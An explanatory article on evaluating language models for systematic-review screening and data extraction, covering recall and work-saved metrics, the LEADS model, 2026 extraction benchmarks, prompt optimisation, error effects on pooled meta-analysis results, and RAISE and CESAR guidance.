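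If a model ranks 17 of a review's 20 eligible studies among the first 50 papers, recall in the top 50 is 85%. This figure depends on the number of eligible studies as well as the model. With 80 eligible studies, even a perfect ranking could put only 50 of them in the top 50, a recall of 62.5%.

Work saved turns the question round and fixes the recall. If the reviewers must read n of N citations to reach a recall of R, then

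work saved = (N − n) / N − (1 − R)

The second term, 0.05, is the share of citations that reviewers could expect to skip if they read in random order and stopped at 95% recall. If they find 19 of the 20 eligible studies after reading 400 citations and skip the remaining 80%, the work saved is 0.80 − 0.05, or 75%.

A team can calculate this only for a finished review, because until then it doesn't know how many eligible studies there are. In a new review, it has to decide when to stop reading without knowing that number. Reading a random sample of the remaining citations is a weak check when eligible studies are rare. Suppose the team reads 300 of the 1,600 remaining citations and finds no eligible studies. If the 1,600 included 14 eligible studies, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The team therefore can't confidently rule out having missed almost as many studies as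 it found.

A single review is also too small to test a model on. If a model finds 17 of 20 eligible studies, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 64% to 95%. A team needs several finished reviews on similar questions, and should report results for each review as well as the combined results.

A tool can have high recall and still save little work. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked which ones dealt with the Spanish plume substantially. All three tools identified the 18 that did, but they also included 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing. The least selective tool would have left people with about 84 of the 102 articles to read, including the 18 relevant ones.

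### LEADS as a screener

Wang and colleagues made 633,759 training examples for LEADS from 21,335 published reviews and the papers and trial records linked to them. About 73% of the examples are eligibility judgments. The overall verdict in each judgment came from the published review, but GPT-4o wrote the rating for each criterion and the reasons, so LEADS learned partly from GPT-4o's answers, including any mistakes in them.

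The main screening test used 200 held-out reviews with 2,000 candidate citations each. LEADS had recall above 80% in the top 50 throughout, and it beat GPT-4o in seven of ten medical areas. Finetuning accounts for only part of this recall. In reviews with up to five included studies, LEADS reached 90%, the Mistral model it was finetuned from reached 84%, and a simple ranking by text similarity reached 81%. LEADS had a larger advantage in reviews with 20 to 25 included studies, where the three methods reached 87%, 76% and 70%, respectively.

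The training data for GPT-4o or Mistral may have included published reviews, so Wang and colleagues ran a second test on 31 reviews published from 2025 onwards, later than those used to train LEADS. Recall in the top 50 was 85% for LEADS and 86% for GPT-4o. A one-point gap on 31 reviews is too small to rank the two models, but the result is good evidence that a model with 7 billion weights can match a much larger one from 2024 on this task. The test doesn't show how LEADS compares with the strongest general models of December 2026.

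Wang and colleagues also report a recall of over 90% in the top 100, and conclude that experts could concentrate on those citations without missing relevant studies. That conclusion is too strong, because in a review with 21 eligible studies, a recall of 90% leaves out two of them.

The reviews in these tests were new to LEADS, came from many medical fields and varied in the number of eligible studies. The 31 recent reviews also tested LEADS on years after those in its training data. This is a weaker test than it seems, because a new review mostly collects older studies, some of which may have been in the training data under another review's criteria. Extraction accuracy did not fall in longer documents.

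Wang and colleagues report no results for reworded instructions, scanned papers, versions of the model trained with other seeds, or deliberately worsened labels. They took the full texts from an online archive that supplies them in machine-readable form, so old scans would be a new kind of input for the model. A team that wanted to use LEADS would have to run these tests itself.

### What changed when experts used it

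Wang and colleagues also ran a user study with 16 experts, although their detailed counts (15 clinicians and two researchers) add up to 17. Each clinician worked through ten review questions, five alone and five with LEADS's ranking and reasons. For each question, they chose up to ten studies from 30 candidates. With LEADS, recall rose from 78% to 81%, and the average time fell from 580 to 449 seconds.

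The time saving is clear, but the three-point gain in recall is uncertain. Each condition covered 75 questions and at most 750 eligible studies. Even if the choices about those studies were all independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 7 points. The paper also describes random assignment in one place but states elsewhere that the experiments were not randomised.

The largest reported gain was on the questions that took longest, 720 to 900 seconds, where recall was 100% with LEADS and 74% without. But LEADS changes how long a question takes, so a question that took 800 seconds with it was probably harder than one that took 800 seconds without it, and the two groups aren't comparable. The task was also much easier than real screening, because up to a third of the candidates were eligible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic test would involve thousands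 of citations.

Two researchers extracted data from 90 trial reports. With LEADS, their accuracy was 85%, compared with 80% without it, and they spent 27% less time per task. Because only two people took part, the difference may reflect how they work.

### Scoring extraction one field at a time

The team should score each field separately, because an average over all fields can hide errors in harder ones, such as the standard error of the main result, behind easy ones, such as the paper's title, which almost every model copies correctly. The team should also count three kinds of error separately. A value is missing if the paper gives it and the model doesn't. It is wrong if the paper gives the value asked for but the model returns a different one, such as the number of patients in the other group. It is invented if the model returns a value that the paper doesn't give.

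Suppose 80 of 100 trial reports give a standard error. The model copies 68 correctly, gets four wrong and leaves eight blank. It also invents a value for three of the 20 reports that don't give one. Recall is 68/80, or 85%, and the column has 75 entries, of which seven (9%) are false. The team can see the blank cells by looking down the column, but it has to open the papers to find the false entries. Asking the model to quote the sentence or table row behind each value makes this faster, and an invented value will often have no such passage.

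The scoring method can also change how models compare. Wang and colleagues first scored text fields automatically, counting an answer as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the trial registry's entry. On study characteristics, LEADS scored 68% and GPT-4o 55%. When two people checked a sample by hand, the gap halved, with LEADS at 66.2% and GPT-4o at 59.7%. LEADS had trained on registry entries and had probably learned their phrasing, which would raise its automatic score.

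In the hand check, accuracy on trial results, the data a meta-analysis needs most, was 56.7% for LEADS, 55.7% for GPT-4o and 53.2% for Mistral before finetuning. With a sample of 75 studies, these differences could easily be due to chance. Finetuning on more than 40,000 examples of this task therefore made little measurable difference to accuracy, and none of the three models was accurate enough to use without checking. Some of the measured error may come from the reference answers, because investigators sometimes enter different figures in the registry from those they publish.

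### Three extraction benchmarks from 2026

Three benchmarks published in 2026 tested general models using prompts alone, without finetuning, so their results are only a baseline for finetuned models. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) used 58 trials from six meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) used 36 studies from a Japanese guideline on sepsis. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) used 43 psychology papers.

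| Benchmark | Models | Fields | Correct | Same answer when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3, GPT-4o-mini | Results, risk of bias, study details | High precision, poor recall | Almost always, in a preliminary check |
| Oami and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 background fields | 81.6–92.4% | 76.3–91.3% |
| Oami and colleagues | The same | Clinical outcomes | 27.8–80.7% | 44.8–65.6% |
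| Simsa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini | 18 fields on methods and reporting | 79.6–91.3% | Not measured |

Oami and colleagues used a different standard for each of their two rows. They counted a background field as error-free if the model captured about 80% of the information, whereas an outcome had to have the right numbers. The looser standard makes the background scores look better, but outcomes are also harder to extract because papers spread them over tables, time points and subgroups.

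In two of the benchmarks, the main problem was that models left data out. In Oami and colleagues' test, 73% to 93% of the outcome errors were missing values and 4% to 10% were invented ones. Li and colleagues found that models missed a lot of data but were usually right about what they returned. Prompts written for each medical topic, which named the outcomes to look for, raised recall by up to 15%.

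Repeatability was poor in the sepsis study. Oami and colleagues ran each model three times over several weeks through its public website, where they couldn't fix the version or the temperature. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same output for 56.9% of outcome fields, but only 27.8% were free of error, so it must have repeated many wrong answers. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and found only formatting differences when they reran some documents.

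Simsa and colleagues tested five newer models and report accuracy for each of 18 fields. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 98.1% for the sample size and 97.2% for the number of measurements per day, but only 72.6% each for the country of data collection and the software used for estimation. A software answer was marked wrong if it omitted even one package from a list. None of the fields was an effect size or a standard error, so Claude Opus 4.6's overall accuracy of 91.3% does not show how well it reads the numbers that a meta-analysis combines.

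They also told the models to answer "check" when unsure, so a model can rank lower without making many more errors. GPT-5 mini came last with 79.6% correct, but it answered "check" for 11.0% of fields and was wrong on 9.3%, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.2. The two models would therefore put about the same number of false values into a dataset, but GPT-5 mini would leave more fields for people to fill in.

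A fair pass mark must account for human error. Simsa and colleagues cite research that found a median error rate of about 25% in human extraction, and other work that found extraction errors in about two thirds of published meta-analyses. Those errors changed the statistical significance of the pooled result in 7% of cases. A model that extracts 90% of fields correctly may be no worse than a single human reviewer, but the comparison is rough because studies define errors differently.

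### A protocol for choosing the prompt

Researchers usually develop prompts by trial and error, without recording the failed versions. *A reproducible optimisation protocol for calibrating prompt-based large language model workflows* (Susnjak, 2026, first posted in May) replaces this with a recorded search. The eligibility criteria and answer format, which define the model's task, stay fixed, and only the surrounding instructions may change, such as advice on borderline cases.

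The search needs two models and a set of labelled abstracts. A small model screens some of the abstracts, and a program scores its answers. A stronger model reads the wrong answers and proposes new instructions, which the small model then tries. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the instructions that scored best on a second group of abstracts, and the researcher tests them on a third group not used in the search.

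The scoring rule gives 1 for a correct decision, 0.4 for a wrong inclusion and 0 for a wrong exclusion, because losing an eligible study is worse than reading an extra paper. Susnjak lets each team choose the value for wrong inclusions and suggests also trying 0.2 and 0.6.

Susnjak tested the method with Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,194 records from a software engineering review, using five seeds. The gains were small, with F1 rising from 0.840 to 0.848 at the best setting. The shortest search raised recall the most, from 89.6% to 93.8%, but also let more papers through. The longest search did worse than the middle one, perhaps because it fitted the instructions too closely to a few examples.

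The scoring rule also wouldn't suit most reviews. The published scores imply that about 62% of the test records were eligible. Suppose only 1% were. Instructions that make the model reject everything would score 0.99, while instructions that find every eligible study and wrongly include 10% of the rest would score 0.94, so the search would choose the useless instructions. To reverse that, a wrong inclusion would have to score about 0.9, well outside the suggested range. A team with few eligible papers should either raise the score for a wrong inclusion or run the search on a sample with a much higher share of eligible papers than the real collection.

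The protocol makes the choice of prompt repeatable. The researcher saves the final instructions with the criteria, the scoring rule, the data split, the seeds, the software versions and the model's answers, so that another team can rerun the search or see why one wording was chosen. Susnjak warns that the same files may give different results once a provider changes its model. A team can also use the protocol with a finetuned model, but a model trained on one instruction may respond badly to new ones, so the candidate prompts should include the training instruction.

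### How one wrong field changes a pooled result

A meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight. In the simplest version, each study's weight is one divided by its squared standard error:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect in study i, and the standard error of the pooled effect is 1 / √(Σ wᵢ). Suppose four studies found an effect of 0.20 and a fifth found 0.00, all with a standard error of 0.10. Each study has a weight of 100, so the pooled effect is 80 / 500, or 0.16. Its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.25, so the treatment appears to work.

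Now suppose a model extracts the fifth standard error as 0.02. That study's weight becomes 2,500, which is 86% of the total instead of 20%. The pooled effect falls to 80 / 2,900, or 0.03, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.06. The treatment appears to do almost nothing, although the model extracted nine of the ten numbers correctly.

| What happens to the fifth study | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
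|---|---|---|
| Everything is correct | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Standard error missing, so the study drops out | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Standard error read as 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Standard error read as 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.06 |

The direction of the mistake matters more than its size. Reading 0.10 as 0.02 lets one study decide the result, while reading it as 0.50, also an error by a factor of five, only removes the study's influence, as a missing value does.

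Many meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and weights the studies more equally when their results disagree. With the common DerSimonian–Laird version, the misread number gives a pooled effect of 0.14, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. This estimate is much closer to the correct answer, but the interval is wider and almost reaches zero.

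Some simple checks would catch this mistake. A standard error five times smaller usually requires about 25 times as many participants, so the team can compare each standard error with the study's sample size. It can also recompute the standard error from the confidence interval in the paper, and leave out each study in turn to see which ones the result depends on. With only five studies, though, people should also check every number in the calculation against the paper it came from. A more accurate model mainly reduces the time this takes.

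### What RAISE asks for

The main guidance for reviewers is *Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis*, or RAISE. Its developers posted the first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in the summer of 2025. They have updated it twice since, according to slides published by the National Academies. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence based their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) on RAISE, and tell authors to follow the latest version.

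Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, sets out four expectations for using AI in reviews. Reviewers remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They may use a tool if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. They should report its use in full, and people should oversee it.

Before choosing a tool, reviewers should ask what it is for, where its training and test data came from, whether anyone has validated it, whether the team can use it competently, and what its terms and documentation allow. Flemyng lists performance claims that come only from the tool's developers as one reason to stop at this point. The published evidence for LEADS comes only from its developers, so LEADS would need an independent test to meet this condition.

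RAISE currently advises reviewers to "proceed with mitigations" with every tool built on a language model. They must either check its outputs or validate it within their own review. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list screening, extraction and quality assessment as tasks that need validation within the review. For drafting text or translating a search query, people check the output itself. According to a summary by the software company Nested Knowledge, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, the April 2026 version of RAISE is stricter about combining results across studies, for which it describes language models as not acceptable. It also describes most rules for when to stop reading a ranked list as overconfident.

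RAISE sets no pass marks, and Flemyng says the field has not agreed on any. The closest equivalent is the stopping rules from CESAR, a Cochrane project that compares AI tools with human reviewers in about 15 review updates. CESAR drops a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the whole 95% interval for recall is below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 92% and 97%, and it also drops a tool if more than 3% of the extracted values contain major errors.

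These rules are designed to remove bad tools, so passing them doesn't prove that a tool is good enough. A tool that finds 27 of 30 eligible studies stays in because its interval reaches about 97%. One that finds 270 of 300 has the same recall but is removed because its interval ends at about 93%. To show that its model is adequate, a team needs to meet the stricter rule in its test plan, which requires the whole interval to be above the threshold. Cochrane was aiming to have CESAR's results in the latter part of 2026.

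In the published review, authors following Cochrane's template name the tool, its version and developer, the date and the purpose. They also describe any customisation or training, how people checked the outputs, how they validated the tool for that review, and its known limitations. For a finetuned model, authors should add the training record described earlier and the recall or error rate for each field that entered the analysis.
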